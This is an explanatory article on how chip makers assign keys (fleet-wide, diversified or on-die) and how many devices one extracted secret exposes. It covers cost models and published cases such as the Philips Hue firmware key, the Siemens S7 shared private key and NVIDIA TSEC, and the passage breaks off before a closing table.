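# Shared and per-device keys in secure chips: how many chips one extracted secret exposes

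## What a chip secret is and three ways to assign keys to a fleet

A secure chip is an integrated circuit that stores secret keys, computes with them and resists attempts to read them out. Bank cards, phone SIMs and pay-TV cards each contain a small secure chip, while phones and servers have larger ones on the circuit board or inside the main processor. The keys decrypt firmware, protect stored data and prove to a distant party that a device is genuine. Extraction means getting a key out of a chip that was meant to keep it, by physical means or through a software flaw.

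The harm from extracting a key depends heavily on how the maker assigned it. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, compares two kinds of smartcard. Pay-TV cards often hold one secret common to all subscribers, so a pirate who breaks a single card can make many counterfeits. A thief who breaks a bank card can steal from the one account linked to it. The blast radius of a secret is the set of chips, and of claims about chips, that nobody can trust after one extraction.

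### Where a root secret sits

A chip computes its other keys from a value called the root secret. Designers can put this secret in several places, and the choice partly determines which chips share it.

A factory prints every copy of a chip design from the same masks, which fix the contents of read-only memory (ROM) and the wiring of the logic gates. A secret in either place is the same in every copy, and the maker can change it only by changing the masks. Fuses, by contrast, are microscopic links that the factory programs once, chip by chip. Altered and unaltered links read as ones and zeros, and the factory can program the same pattern into every chip or a different one into each. Flash memory, where smartcards commonly keep their keys, offers the same choice and also allows rewriting.

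The last option derives a key from the chip itself instead of storing one. No two dies are exactly alike, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns the small differences into a number specific to each die. One common type reads the random state of some memory cells at power-on, then applies error correction so that the same chip gives the same number every time. Anderson is unenthusiastic about PUFs, partly because they depend on variation that the factory is trying to eliminate, so a change in the manufacturing process can make the design insecure without anyone noticing.

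A single chip may hold more than one kind of secret. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a security subsystem with two root keys. One, the UID, is unique to the device. Since the A9 processor, the subsystem has generated the UID with its own random number generator during manufacturing and written it to the fuses itself, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. The other, the GID, is common to all devices with the same processor model. The number of chips that an extraction exposes therefore depends on which key is extracted.

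### Deriving many keys from one

A key derivation function (KDF) takes a secret key and some other data, which may be public, and returns a new key. The standard American reference is Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Chen builds KDFs from pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key. For a fleet of devices the computation looks like this:

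K_i = KDF(M, label, ID_i)

M is the master key, the label identifies the purpose of the new key, and ID_i is the identifier of device i, such as its serial number. K_i is the resulting diversified key. AES-CMAC is a pseudorandom function that returns 128 bits at a time. To derive a 256-bit key with it, the KDF runs it twice under M, on inputs that differ only in a counter, and joins the two outputs.

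Anyone who has M and the serial numbers can recompute all the device keys. But someone who has only K_7 is no closer to K_8, and the generic way to recover M is to try every possible value, up to 2^128 of them for a 128-bit master key. Chen requires key separation, meaning that exposing some derived keys must not weaken the others. This holds only if the maker feeds in different data for each device, because two chips with the same identifier and the same label get the same key.

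KDFs also run inside chips. Apple's encryption hardware uses keys derived from the UID or the GID. Software can request operations with these keys but cannot read them. NVIDIA documents a hardware version of Chen's function for its Jetson embedded computers. This version derives keys from a key held in a hardware key slot.

### Symmetric keys and key pairs

With a symmetric key, whoever checks a chip's answers must have the chip's secret or be able to compute it, and could therefore forge those answers. A chip with a key pair instead signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without being able to sign.

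A public key does not identify its owner, so the issuer, usually the chip maker, signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A higher key may certify the issuer's signing key, and another may certify that one, up to a root that the verifier already trusts. This sequence is called a certificate chain. The private keys at the top are usually stored in a hardware security module (HSM), which Apple defines as a "specialized tamper-resistant computer that safeguards and manages digital keys". Classic HSMs have a robust metal case and erase their key memory when someone opens it.

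The verifier has to store different data in each case. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model for attestation, lists the possibilities: a trust anchor such as the issuer's root certificate, a database of the devices' public keys, or a carefully secured list of symmetric keys. A thief gains nothing by copying the trust anchor or the public keys, but the list of symmetric keys is as sensitive as the chips themselves.

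A maker can still copy one private key into every chip it sells, so using key pairs does not guarantee that each chip has its own private key.

### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software or configuration it runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) gives a complete example. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD server processors that encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud operator's software cannot read it. The customer, here the verifier, wants evidence that the machine runs under this protection with the right code.

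1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the nonce. The virtual machine passes it to a small security processor on the AMD die, in a 64-byte field reserved for data of the requester's choice.
2. The security processor writes a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the nonce, the firmware versions, and a measurement: a cryptographic hash of what AMD's hardware loaded into the virtual machine at launch. One changed byte in the measured pages gives a different hash.
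3. The security processor signs the report with its attestation key. It derives this key from secrets in the chip's fuses together with the firmware version, so each chip has its own key and gets a new one when its firmware changes.
4. The verifier fetches the certificate for that chip and firmware version and follows the chain upward. An intermediate AMD key signed the chip's certificate; AMD's root key, which AMD keeps in HSMs, signed the intermediate one. The verifier compares the root with a copy it already has, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one, and looks for the chip's certificate on AMD's revocation list.
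5. The verifier checks the signature, then the contents. The nonce must be the one it sent, the measurement must match the software it expects, and the firmware must be recent enough.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The measurement ties the report only to the code present at launch, so a break-in an hour later leaves it unchanged. The signature shows that something with the chip's attestation key answered this challenge, but not that the chip itself did. A laptop with a copy of the key would produce an equally valid signature, and calculations of blast radius in attestation start from this fact.

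### The three hierarchies

Take a fleet of 1,000 chips. The maker can assign their keys in three basic ways:

```
FLEET-WIDE KEY     one value K, copied
                   chip 1: K     chip 2: K     ...  chip 1,000: K

DIVERSIFIED KEYS   one master M, K_i = KDF(M, ID_i)
                   chip 1: K_1   chip 2: K_2   ...  chip 1,000: K_1000

ON-DIE KEYS        no common value, each chip makes its own
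                   chip 1: R_1   chip 2: R_2   ...  chip 1,000: R_1000
```

With a fleet-wide key, all 1,000 chips hold the same secret and the maker keeps a copy, so there are at least 1,001 copies. If the key is symmetric, every verifier needs a copy too.

With diversified keys, each chip holds a value that no other chip has. The maker keeps M, ideally in an HSM, and so does any verifier that must recompute the chips' keys. The security of the design depends on where else M is stored. Chen describes two uses of a KDF. In the first, only one party knows the key-derivation key, and it distributes the derived keys. In the second, several parties hold the key-derivation key and derive keys themselves. If a maker follows the second pattern and puts M in every chip so that each can derive its own key, M becomes a fleet-wide key, and an attacker who extracts it from one chip can derive the keys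 of the others.

Only one copy of an on-die key exists. If it is the private half of a key pair, the chip exports the public half, the issuer certifies it, and the verifier needs only the issuer's root certificate. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the public key's path from chip to issuer still needs protection, since an attacker who inserts their own public key gets a certificate for it. The issuer's signing key also remains a single point of failure, but it stays in the issuer's HSM and never ships to a customer. If the on-die key is symmetric and nobody has a copy, as with Apple's UID, it can protect data on the device, but no outsider can check an answer computed with it.

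In a common variant between the second and third arrangements, the factory generates 1,000 unrelated random keys on its own equipment and copies one into each chip. Extracting one of these keys exposes only one chip, as with on-die generation. But the factory has handled all 1,000 keys, so a thief who steals its list doesn't need a master key. According to Anderson, a British intelligence agency obtained the keys of millions of SIM cards this way, from the systems that loaded the keys into the cards.

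### Why designers assume that some chip will be opened

In many products the owner is the adversary. A pay-TV subscriber may want free channels, and the buyer of a games console may want to run copied games. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner of an attesting device must not be able to extract its keys, because the owner could then forge its statements. But the owner has the chip and can attack it unsupervised, with no time limit.

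In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and rated products by which of these groups they could stop. Anderson considers the scheme dated because outsiders can now rent the instruments that once set funded organisations apart. Chips also become easier to attack over time, because a fuse programmed at the factory keeps its value for the life of the chip while laboratory methods improve every year. In 2000, an IBM designer predicted that electron microscopes would one day read a smartcard's memory directly. Researchers did this in 2016, and cards sold in the years between that were still in use had only their original defences.

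A shared key makes the attacker's task even easier. Some ways of reading a chip destroy it, and Anderson rates one such method as of limited interest against keys that differ from device to device. An attacker can destroy nine chips while learning the method and still read a fleet-wide key from the tenth, whereas if each chip has its own key, every failed attempt destroys the key being sought. This protects attestation keys less than it may appear to, because a successfully extracted key can still sign after its chip is destroyed.

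Some designs do not defend against invasive physical attacks. Asad and colleagues list these attacks as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, which assumes that whoever hosts the machine will not attempt them. A verifier who does not trust the host has to assume that the host may hold the attestation keys of some of its chips.

### Why makers share keys all the same

Wong (2021), in *WTF are these security chips?*, calls putting the same key in every device "dumb", which is hard to dispute as a general rule for new designs. Shared keys persist because they save a lot of work.

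A shared key simplifies production because every chip leaves the line identical. No machine has to generate a key for each chip, load it, confirm it and record which chip received it. *Provisioning Devices Securely* (McLellan, 2016) reports a talk by Asaf Ashkenazi of the security firm Cryptography Research, who said that unique keys require a trusted factory floor, often on another continent, add manufacturing expense, and need an online service, itself a security risk, to carry the keys to whoever will later check the devices. Letting the chip generate its own key keeps the secret out of the factory's hands, but it takes time on the production line and requires a good random number generator on the die.

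To load a secret into a chip safely, the factory would like to encrypt it, but the chip must then already hold a key to decrypt it. Ashkenazi's first example of a solution was a global key, fixed at design time, that protects each chip's unique key during delivery. A fleet with individual keys may therefore still rely on a shared key to deliver them.

A shared key also makes firmware updates simpler. If all 1,000 chips share a decryption key, the maker encrypts each update once and publishes one file. If each chip has its own key, the maker has to prepare 1,000 versions, or encrypt the update under a single new key and then encrypt that key 1,000 times, once under each chip's wrapping key (a key used to encrypt other keys).

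Finally, a fleet-wide key removes the need for a key database. A list of symmetric keys takes little storage (1,000 keys of 256 bits fill 32 kilobytes), but it must stay secret, last as long as the devices do, and be available whenever a verifier needs it. Two chips that share a fleet-wide key can also authenticate each other with no network connection. Diversified keys keep much of this convenience, since a verifier with the master key can recompute any device's key from its serial number.

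## How to count the chips that one extraction exposes

Since one chip can hold both shared and individual keys, a reviewer has to count the exposed chips secret by secret.

### Auditing the secrets

NIST, the American standards institute, advises organisations in its draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) to prepare for a compromise by keeping an inventory of their keys. It also recommends recording which other keys each key protects, because whoever responds to a leak will need to know. For a secure chip, the inventory can follow five steps.

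1. List every secret in the chip, including those left over from production. Best (2024), an engineer at the chip company Rambus, showed in a conference talk how they accumulate. The designers put one key in the circuit itself. The factory adds a second when it tests the wafer and a third at final test, when it also sets up the chip's PUF. The key in the circuit is a fleet-wide key, however carefully the factory handles the others.
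2. Record who else holds the secret or can compute it. Other chips are the obvious candidates, but the factory's test equipment, the maker's HSMs and the verifiers belong on the list too. In the protocol that Best describes, the verifier derives each device's keys for itself, so an attacker may prefer to break the verifier.
3. Work out what an attacker could compute from the secret. Follow every derivation, and every key that this one decrypts, until no new keys appear. If one root secret yields both a storage key and an attestation key, extracting it counts as extracting both.
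4. Write down the secret's job: decrypting firmware, protecting data or proving identity. A secret with two jobs needs two entries.
5. Note what more the attacker needs before using it. A storage key is useless to someone who does not have the encrypted data. A fleet-wide wrapping key opens a chip's fuses only for someone who has also read those fuses. The key must also still work when the attacker gets it. ENISA, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), gives the example of a card with individual keys that the operator disables within days of a reported loss, so that an extraction lasting a week comes too late. A system-wide key might still be worth a year's work.

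The answers to step 2 need checking against real chips, because a factory can copy a key that the design document calls unique. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025) describes a case involving radios that run the Meshtastic messaging software. The software was designed to give each device an independent private key, generated the first time it started, but one vendor started a single device and copied its memory to every other device in the production run. The whole run therefore shared one private key, making it a batch key. The problem came to light when a customer bought two of the devices.

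### Three measures of exposure

An attacker who extracts a chip's secrets may learn secrets that other chips also hold, read data encrypted in the past, or make false claims that a verifier will accept. NIST separates the last two by the type of key. A leaked encryption key exposes past and future data encrypted under it. Someone with a leaked signing key can sign false statements, which also casts doubt on the genuine ones.

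The table applies the three measures to an imaginary fleet of 1,000,000 chips. It includes the issuer's signing key, which is in the maker's HSM and not in any chip, because attestation depends on it.

| Key that leaks | Chips with a known secret | Past data that becomes readable | False claims that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide firmware decryption key (a separate key signs the updates) | 1,000,000 | Every firmware file encrypted under it | None |
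| One chip's own storage key | 1 | Whatever that chip encrypted under it | None to an outside verifier |
| One chip's own attestation key | 1 | None | Any statement in that chip's name |
| Master key for diversified authentication keys | 1,000,000 | None | Any answer in the name of any chip |
| Issuer's signing key | 0 | None | Any statement in the name of any number of invented chips |

For a verifier, losing the issuer's key is worse than losing the firmware key, because an attacker with the issuer's key can certify any number of fictitious chips. The firmware key doesn't let anyone forge an attestation, though it could still do harm indirectly, since someone who can read the code can search it for flaws. Counting only chips gives the opposite ranking, with the loss of the firmware key as catastrophic and the loss of the issuer's key as harmless. That ranking is right for a company that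 wants to keep its code private.

The date of the extraction also matters. In NIST's example, a signed message arrives on day 1 and the signing key leaks on day 15. The receiver can still trust the message if they have stored it safely since day 1, before anyone could have forged it. A verifier can trust old attestations it has stored in the same way, but only if it knows when the key leaked. NIST calls an undetected compromise the worst kind.

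### Exposure after k extractions

The number of chips with a known secret is the only measure we can calculate with a formula. Suppose an attacker extracts the same kind of secret from k chips in a fleet of N.

```
FLEET-WIDE KEY      N
INDEPENDENT KEYS    k
m EQUAL BATCHES     about N × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k)
```

With a fleet-wide key, the first extraction exposes all N chips. With independent keys, each extraction exposes one chip. With keys diversified from a master key, each extraction also exposes one chip, unless the opened chip contains the master key, in which case all N are exposed.

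The batch formula assumes that a fleet of N chips is divided into m equal batches, each with its own key, and that the attacker extracts keys from k chips picked at random. Each chip comes from outside a given batch with probability 1 − 1/m, so all k chips do with probability (1 − 1/m)^k. On average, the attacker therefore learns the keys of m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k) batches. Each batch has N/m chips, so the expected number of exposed chips is N × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k). This is approximate because the attacker cannot pick the same chip twice, but the error is small when batches are large. Setting m = 1 gives the fleet-wide result, and setting m = N gives almost exactly k.

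For N = 1,000,000, m = 100 and k = 10, the three results are:

- a fleet-wide key exposes 1,000,000 chips;
- independent keys expose 10 chips;
- batch keys expose 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 95,600 chips.

The batch figure is an average over random picks. If the lot number is printed on the package, an attacker can choose one chip from each of ten batches and expose 100,000 chips, but ten chips bought in one box may all come from the same batch and expose only 10,000. Random extractions also expose fewer new chips as they continue, because more of them land in batches that are already exposed. 100 random extractions expose about 634,000 chips.

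If the chips use key pairs, a reviewer can detect batch keys by comparing the public halves from a random sample of chips and looking for repeats. With 100 equal batches, a sample of 30 chips contains at least one repeated key more than 99% of the time. Smaller batches need larger samples. This method doesn't work for symmetric keys, which have no public half to compare.

Researchers on wireless sensor networks faced this problem more than twenty years ago. *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks* (Chan, Perrig and Song, 2003) examines networks in which each device receives a random set of keys, so an attacker who captures a few devices also learns keys that other devices use. The usual measure in that field is the proportion of network connections broken after an adversary has compromised s devices. *A Generalised Formula for Calculating the Resilience of Random Key Predistribution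 Schemes* (Kendall, Kendall and Kendall, 2012) defines this measure and corrects the formula that Chan and colleagues gave for it.

Chan and colleagues proposed that two devices in a wireless sensor network should connect only if they share several keys. According to *On resilience and connectivity of secure wireless sensor networks* (2019), this rule protects better when the attacker captures few devices and worse when the attacker captures many. The result carries over to chip fleets, where the ranking of two designs can also depend on k. A reviewer should therefore compute exposure for several values of k, including some that seem pessimistic.

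Designers sometimes share keys across a batch for reasons other than cost. In *The Birthmark Standard*, Ryan (2026) proposes that groups of more than 1,000 cameras share tables of keys so that a photograph can be authenticated without identifying the camera. Ryan accepts that one extraction affects every camera with the same table.

### One-time cost and cost per chip

The formulas take k as given. How large k becomes depends on what the attacker pays, and a simple model splits the bill in two:

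total cost = F + c × k

F is the one-time cost of the practice chips, instruments and months of expert work needed to develop the attack. The cost per chip, c, covers obtaining a target, preparing it, using the instruments and any failed attempts. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in five, c is $50,000.

Suppose F is $1m and c is $50,000, both invented figures, and an attacker wants to expose 1,000 chips. With a fleet-wide key, one extraction is enough, for a total of $1.05m. With independent keys, the attacker needs 1,000 extractions, which cost $50m on top of F, for a total of $51m. With the batch keys in the fleet above, one extraction exposes 10,000 chips, so an attacker who will accept any 1,000 chips pays $1.05m, the same as with a fleet-wide key.

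The model can also be used to calculate when an attack is profitable. Suppose the attacker earns $2,000 from each exposed chip. With independent keys, the attacker loses $48,000 on each extraction, so there is no financial reason to attack even if the method is free. With a fleet-wide key, the attacker recovers the investment after 525 chips.

Security engineers call the second situation "break once, run everywhere". Wouters, in lecture slides on embedded security, uses the phrase for attacks that scale, contrasts the effort of discovering an attack with the effort of exploiting it, and gives pay-TV cards and console modchips as examples. The phrase covers two weaknesses, a reusable secret and a reusable method. Pay-TV pirates could reuse an extracted secret, so later copies needed no extraction. Unique keys prevent this, but they don't stop an attacker from reusing a method. The maker of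 a modchip, a small circuit that defeats a console's protections, reuses a method, though each customer still has to install a chip.

Under ENISA's rules for European certification, a laboratory scores each attack on a smartcard once for "identification" (developing and demonstrating it) and once for "exploitation" (repeating it on another chip using a written script), then adds the two scores to get the attack's rating. If identification yields a master key common to all the chips, exploitation generally earns no points, because the script can contain the key.

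A common master key can greatly lower a chip's rating. A hypothetical attack might take more than a month, an expert and specialised equipment to develop, which scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points. Repeating it might take most of a week, a less skilled operator and the same class of equipment, which scores 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 points. If no easier attack exists, the total of 23 places the chip in the second-lowest of four resistance classes. If the attack reveals a common master key, only the 13 points for development count, and the chip gets no rating.

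These scores have limits as estimates of F and c. The total covers developing the attack once and repeating it once, so it doesn't grow with the number of chips, and a reviewer should ask for the two parts separately. ENISA also assumes that the first attacker shares the script with everyone else, which it acknowledges is the worst case. Rival criminal groups may keep their methods secret, in which case F applies to each group separately.

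IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) describes how the security firm read data out of the one-time-programmable memory of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. It estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips, then one to two days for each target. With one set of instruments, extracting independent keys from 1,000 chips would then take 1,000 to 2,000 days, while extracting one key shared by all of them would take less than three weeks, including development.

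IOActive concludes that products with a per-device secret face no significant additional risk, while products with a shared secret face a substantial one. This is reasonable if the attacker needs thousands of keys, but it understates the risk to products with per-device secrets if a single key is enough, as it may be for forging attestations. The firm also considers it highly likely that other products with the same family of memory blocks and the same manufacturing process are vulnerable. An attacker who has spent F on one product may therefore spend less on the next.

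### Why the cost per chip can fall

The $51m estimate assumed that the thousandth extraction costs as much as the first. But chips with different keys still have the same layout, so whatever an attacker learns about the layout applies to the whole family. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack based on this observation.

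The attacker starts with a training device, a chip from the target family whose key they can set. They record laser-microscope images of the chip while it holds many different known keys, and train neural networks to predict the key bits from the images. This avoids the traditionally slow and expensive job of finding where on the chip the key is stored. The trained networks can then predict another chip's unknown key from one or a few images.

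The researchers tried this on the key memory of a Xilinx FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer can configure), the working memory of a Texas Instruments microcontroller and the registers of an Intel FPGA. On the Xilinx chip, which held a 256-bit key, they trained five networks for each of 50 bits. For each bit, at least three of the five networks gave the right value for every test image.

They also estimated the cost. Renting a suitable microscope with an operator costs about $300 an hour. At that rate, the training images, which count toward F, cost $509 for the Xilinx key memory and about $52,000 for the hardest case, the microcontroller with its memory full of unrelated random data. A single image took between 2 and 13 minutes, or roughly $10 to $65. Obtaining the target and opening its package cost extra, so the imaging cost is only part of c, but it shows how much the repeated work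 can shrink once the training is done. If c fell from $50,000 to $1,000 in the invented example, extracting 1,000 independent keys would cost $2m instead of $51m.

The researchers did not extract a key from a second device, which is the step that matters most for blast radius. They tested the networks on new images from the training setup and expected differences between devices to be smaller than the noise between measurements. That expectation is plausible but unconfirmed. They also concede that the method cannot extract a key from ROM or one-time-programmable fuses when the attacker cannot load different keys into a training device. It can still extract the working keys that such a key decrypts, because the chip has to put them in registers to use them.

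A designer can make it harder for an attacker to practise. ENISA gives an attack no extra points if anyone can obtain chips with known secrets, and 9 points if the maker keeps such samples under its strictest controls. If the chip generates its keys internally and cannot release them, ENISA rates such samples as impractical to obtain. Such keys may therefore raise F as well as forcing the attacker to spend c on every chip. The protection is weaker if the maker also sells a similar chip with fewer protections, which ENISA calls a sibling product, because an attacker can practise on that instead.

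### When extraction needs only software

Physical extraction always takes some work per chip, since someone must obtain the chip and put it under an instrument. A software flaw can remove even that work, because once an attacker has a working program, running it on another chip takes a few minutes of computer time and leaves the chip intact. The software extraction from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors shows that this can happen to high-end chips. ENISA's own example of exploitation that takes little effort is a script published on the internet.

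With F still at $1m, the cost of exposing 1,000 chips changes as follows:

| Cost per chip (c) | Fleet-wide key | Independent keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1.05m | $51m | 49 |
| $1,000 | $1.001m | $2m | 2 |
| $10 | $1.00m | $1.01m | 1.01 |

At $10 per chip, giving each chip its own key adds 1% to the attacker's costs. k is then limited by the number of chips on which the attacker can run the program before the maker fixes the flaw. An outsider may be able to run it on only a handful, while a data-centre operator who wants to deceive a verifier can run it on every machine in the building.

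Unique keys still protect the chips that the attacker never reaches, which a fleet-wide key would not. But the verifier rarely knows which chips those are, because a software extraction may leave no trace. Suppose a flaw was exploitable for a year on 1,000,000 chips and the attacker extracted 300 keys. The formula for independent keys gives an exposure of 300, but the verifier cannot tell which 300 and has reason to doubt all 1,000,000 until the maker fixes the flaw and gives the chips new keys.

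## One key shared by every chip

An attacker needs to extract a fleet-wide key from only one chip, so the cost of attacking each chip no longer limits how many are exposed. Designers still choose such keys when a task seems to require the same value in every device. The harm from a leak then depends on what the key can do beyond that task.

### Jobs that call for a common key

One use of a shared key is to encrypt firmware, so that the maker can publish a single update file that its own devices can decrypt but its competitors cannot.

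A shared key can also let products recognise each other. A lamp from one manufacturer may have to join a network run by another's controller, with no internet connection and no list of serial numbers. ZigBee Light Link, a radio standard for smart lighting, uses a master key for this. Every certified product contains a copy, so in practice it is a fleet-wide key that spans manufacturers. According to *IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, the controller sends a joining lamp the network's own key, encrypted under a key computed from the master key and two random numbers that the devices have just exchanged. The encrypting key is different each time a lamp joins, but the random numbers travel unencrypted, so an eavesdropper with the master key can compute it too. The ZigBee Alliance gave the master key only to members developing certified products, but it leaked in 2015.

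A third use of a shared key is to deliver individual secrets to chips in the factory. Ashkenazi proposed a global key for this, and NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* documents a similar one for Tegra processors. The device maker encrypts the fuse data in its HSM under a shared platform key, and the chip decrypts it with a copy of the key in its internal ROM. Tegra chips come with 64 of these keys, and NVIDIA can give a device maker a unique one on request. But if every chip's ROM contains all 64 keys, an attacker could still extract one device maker's key from a chip sold to another.

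### The Philips Hue firmware key

Philips Hue smart lamps contain a radio chip with a processor, an AES engine and fuses that block outside access to its memory. Ronen and colleagues wanted to load their own firmware onto these lamps, so they wrote a program that impersonated a lamp and recorded the update file the Philips controller sent it. The file did not depend on the lamp's address, so they concluded that at least all lamps of the same model shared one key.

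They then recovered the key from a lamp by measuring the chip's power consumption while it checked update files. This took a few days and equipment worth a few hundred dollars. They did not need a genuine update for that model.

The lamps used AES-CCM, a standard method that encrypts a file and computes an authentication tag over it with the same key, so the researchers could write updates as well as read them. In their first test, they decrypted an existing update, changed some text, computed a new tag and encrypted the file again. A lamp accepted the altered update. They describe the key as common to one model, but this test suggests Philips shared it more widely, because they had recovered the key from lamps with an Atmel chip and the update was for older lamps with a Texas Instruments chip.

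Nobody outside Philips knows how many lamps had the key. Ronen and colleagues suppose that smart lighting made up 5% of the company's consumer lighting sales in 2015, and infer that Philips shipped millions of smart lighting units that year. By their figures, 5% is about €26m. Even two million units would then have sold for an average of only €13 each, so the true number may be lower.

A separate flaw made the key more dangerous. Hue lamps are supposed to obey a new controller only if it is within about a metre, but a bug in Atmel's software let an ordinary transmitter take them over from much further away. With the firmware key as well, an attacker could have made each infected lamp reprogram its neighbours. The researchers calculated how many randomly placed lamps a city needs before such an infection spreads across it:

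N = 1.128 × A / (π × (D/2)²)

A is the area of the city and D is the distance over which one lamp can infect another. For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres, a distance of 100 metres gives about 15,000 lamps. Philips engineers told the researchers that the range in a dense city could be less than 30 metres, and at 30 metres the formula gives about 168,000 lamps. The researchers tested the two halves of the worm separately, on their own lamps, and never built the whole worm.

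In October 2016 Philips released an update that cut the takeover range to a metre or less. The update addressed the spread of an infection but not the leaked key. Even a complete fix would have missed the lamps still in warehouses, which an attacker could infect as soon as someone switched them on. An infection could also block all later updates to a lamp. Repairing the lamp would then mean opening it, and Philips had glued it shut and filled it with potting compound.

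Ronen and colleagues recommend public-key signatures or an individual key for each lamp. They say individual keys need only support on the maker's server, since the ZigBee update standard already allows them. But the factory would also have to load a different key into each lamp, which is much of the work that makers avoid by sharing one. Ronen and colleagues are less confident in hardening the chip against power measurements, which they consider too expensive for a lamp and no help if the key leaks some other way.

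### The private key of Siemens S7 controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs machines such as conveyor belts and robotic arms. In 2013, Siemens introduced public-key cryptography with fixed keys for its S7-1200 and S7-1500 PLCs. Siemens explains in *SSB-898115* that practical systems for distributing and managing keys did not exist for industrial equipment at the time, and that it could not justify the extra work for customers.

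Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* describes how the security firm's researchers obtained one of the private keys. The key was not in the firmware files they examined, so they used a software flaw to read it from a controller's memory. They only later discovered that every controller in the product line had the same key. Siemens' *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) confirmed that an attack on a single controller could reveal the key of its whole family.

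Claroty also found that a key specific to a model and its firmware protected configurations and code, and that a key common to the whole family protected them when the first key was not known. A narrow key does little to limit how many chips an extracted secret exposes if the system will fall back on a wider one.

With the private key, an attacker could decrypt a controller's configuration, recover the password hash and log in with full rights, whatever protection level the owner had set. They could also intercept and read or alter traffic between a controller and an engineer's workstation. Both attacks required something besides the key, such as access to the plant's network or a copy of the project file. The configuration also contained keys and passwords for the controller's other encrypted connections, so the shared key exposed each controller's own secrets too.

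Neither company says how many controllers are affected. The advisory covers all S7-1200s with firmware older than version 4.5.0 and all S7-1500s with firmware older than 2.9.2. It also lists a simulator and a software controller that runs on a PC. A shared key is only as safe as the least protected product that contains it. If these programs contain the same global key, as their inclusion implies, an attacker could have looked for it in a program on their own computer instead of in the hardware.

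Siemens could replace the scheme because its controllers accept new firmware. Since version 17 of its engineering software, an individual password protects each device's configuration, and TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, protects the connections. Besides updating the firmware, customers had to update the project for each controller and load it again. Siemens planned no fix for one PC-based controller. The company knew of no attacks that had used the key, but considered them increasingly likely.

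Giving each controller its own key did not stop extraction. *Nope, S7ill not Secure* (Adir, Biham and colleagues, 2024) describes how they obtained the private key of an S7-1500 under the new scheme by using a function meant for retrieving a controller's configuration. If the owner set no configuration password, it was empty by default, which made the key easy to decrypt. An attacker on a plant's network could repeat this on each controller there, but the keys from one plant would no longer give access to the controllers in another.

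### The secrets in NVIDIA's Falcon processor

Falcon is a small control processor that NVIDIA designed for its graphics chips and later used for many other jobs. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) explains that most Falcons hold no secrets. A few have a cryptographic coprocessor that can load any of 64 secret values. One such Falcon is TSEC, the security processor inside the Tegra X1, the main chip of the Nintendo Switch. TSEC's most privileged mode runs only code that NVIDIA has signed.

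TSEC became central to the Nintendo Switch's security in November 2018. Nintendo had by then sold millions of consoles with a flaw in their boot ROM, which it could not change. According to plutooo's *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, Nintendo responded with an update that made TSEC restart the chip's separate boot processor and decrypt the next stage of the boot software. The update restored secure booting on consoles that attackers already controlled and introduced new keys, but this protection failed because TSEC had its own flaws.

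vbe0201 reports in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that secret 0x00 is the same in all TSEC engines, while secret 0x3F is unique to each console. The unique value comes from the chip's support for HDCP, the copy protection for video cables. hexkyz and SciresM found that slot 0x3F stays empty unless the firmware requests it. Nintendo's firmware could derive one key from secret 0x00 alone and another from both secrets. Anyone who extracts 0x00 can compute the first key for every console, but computing the second also requires each console's own 0x3F.

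Several researchers made TSEC compute with its secrets without being able to read them, which plutooo calls oracle access. An attacker with oracle access needs a working console for every computation. plutooo removed that need by lowering the chip's voltage until it made errors, then calculating the secrets from the faulty results. The write-up contains hashes of 64 secrets instead of the secrets themselves, and labels three of them as NVIDIA's code signing key, NVIDIA's code encryption key and a key belonging to Nintendo. Since slot 0x3F may have been empty, the list is not evidence that plutooo extracted a console's individual key.

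Sources only partly document how far the shared secrets extend beyond the Switch. The statement about secret 0x00 covers all TSEC engines. The signing key must also be the same in every chip that accepts the same signed code, because the signature is symmetric. According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, TSEC checks the signature by deriving a key from secret 0x01, encrypting a hash of the code with that key, and comparing the result with the supplied signature.

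The evidence for graphics cards is much thinner. hexkyz and SciresM trace Falcon processors through NVIDIA's graphics chips up to the Pascal and Volta generations. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the same security modes in graphics processors, where the hardware also checks the signature on the most trusted code. But two chips can have the same processor design and different fuse values, so these sources don't establish whether a graphics card contains the Switch's secrets.

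NVIDIA and Nintendo could do little for consoles already sold, because the secrets are in fuses. Signatures also cannot be revoked, according to vbe0201, so an attacker can run old signed code with a known flaw and still get the same keys from the chip. Nintendo's 2018 update worked for a while by moving to secrets that attackers did not have, but that is no longer possible once an attacker has all the shared secrets.

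### Reading firmware and forging it

The symmetric key a chip uses to check updates can also create them, so an attacker who extracts it can forge updates. With public-key signatures, the chip contains only the verification key, and the signing key stays in the maker's HSM.

The table shows what an attacker can do after reading everything in one chip, if all chips contain the same values.

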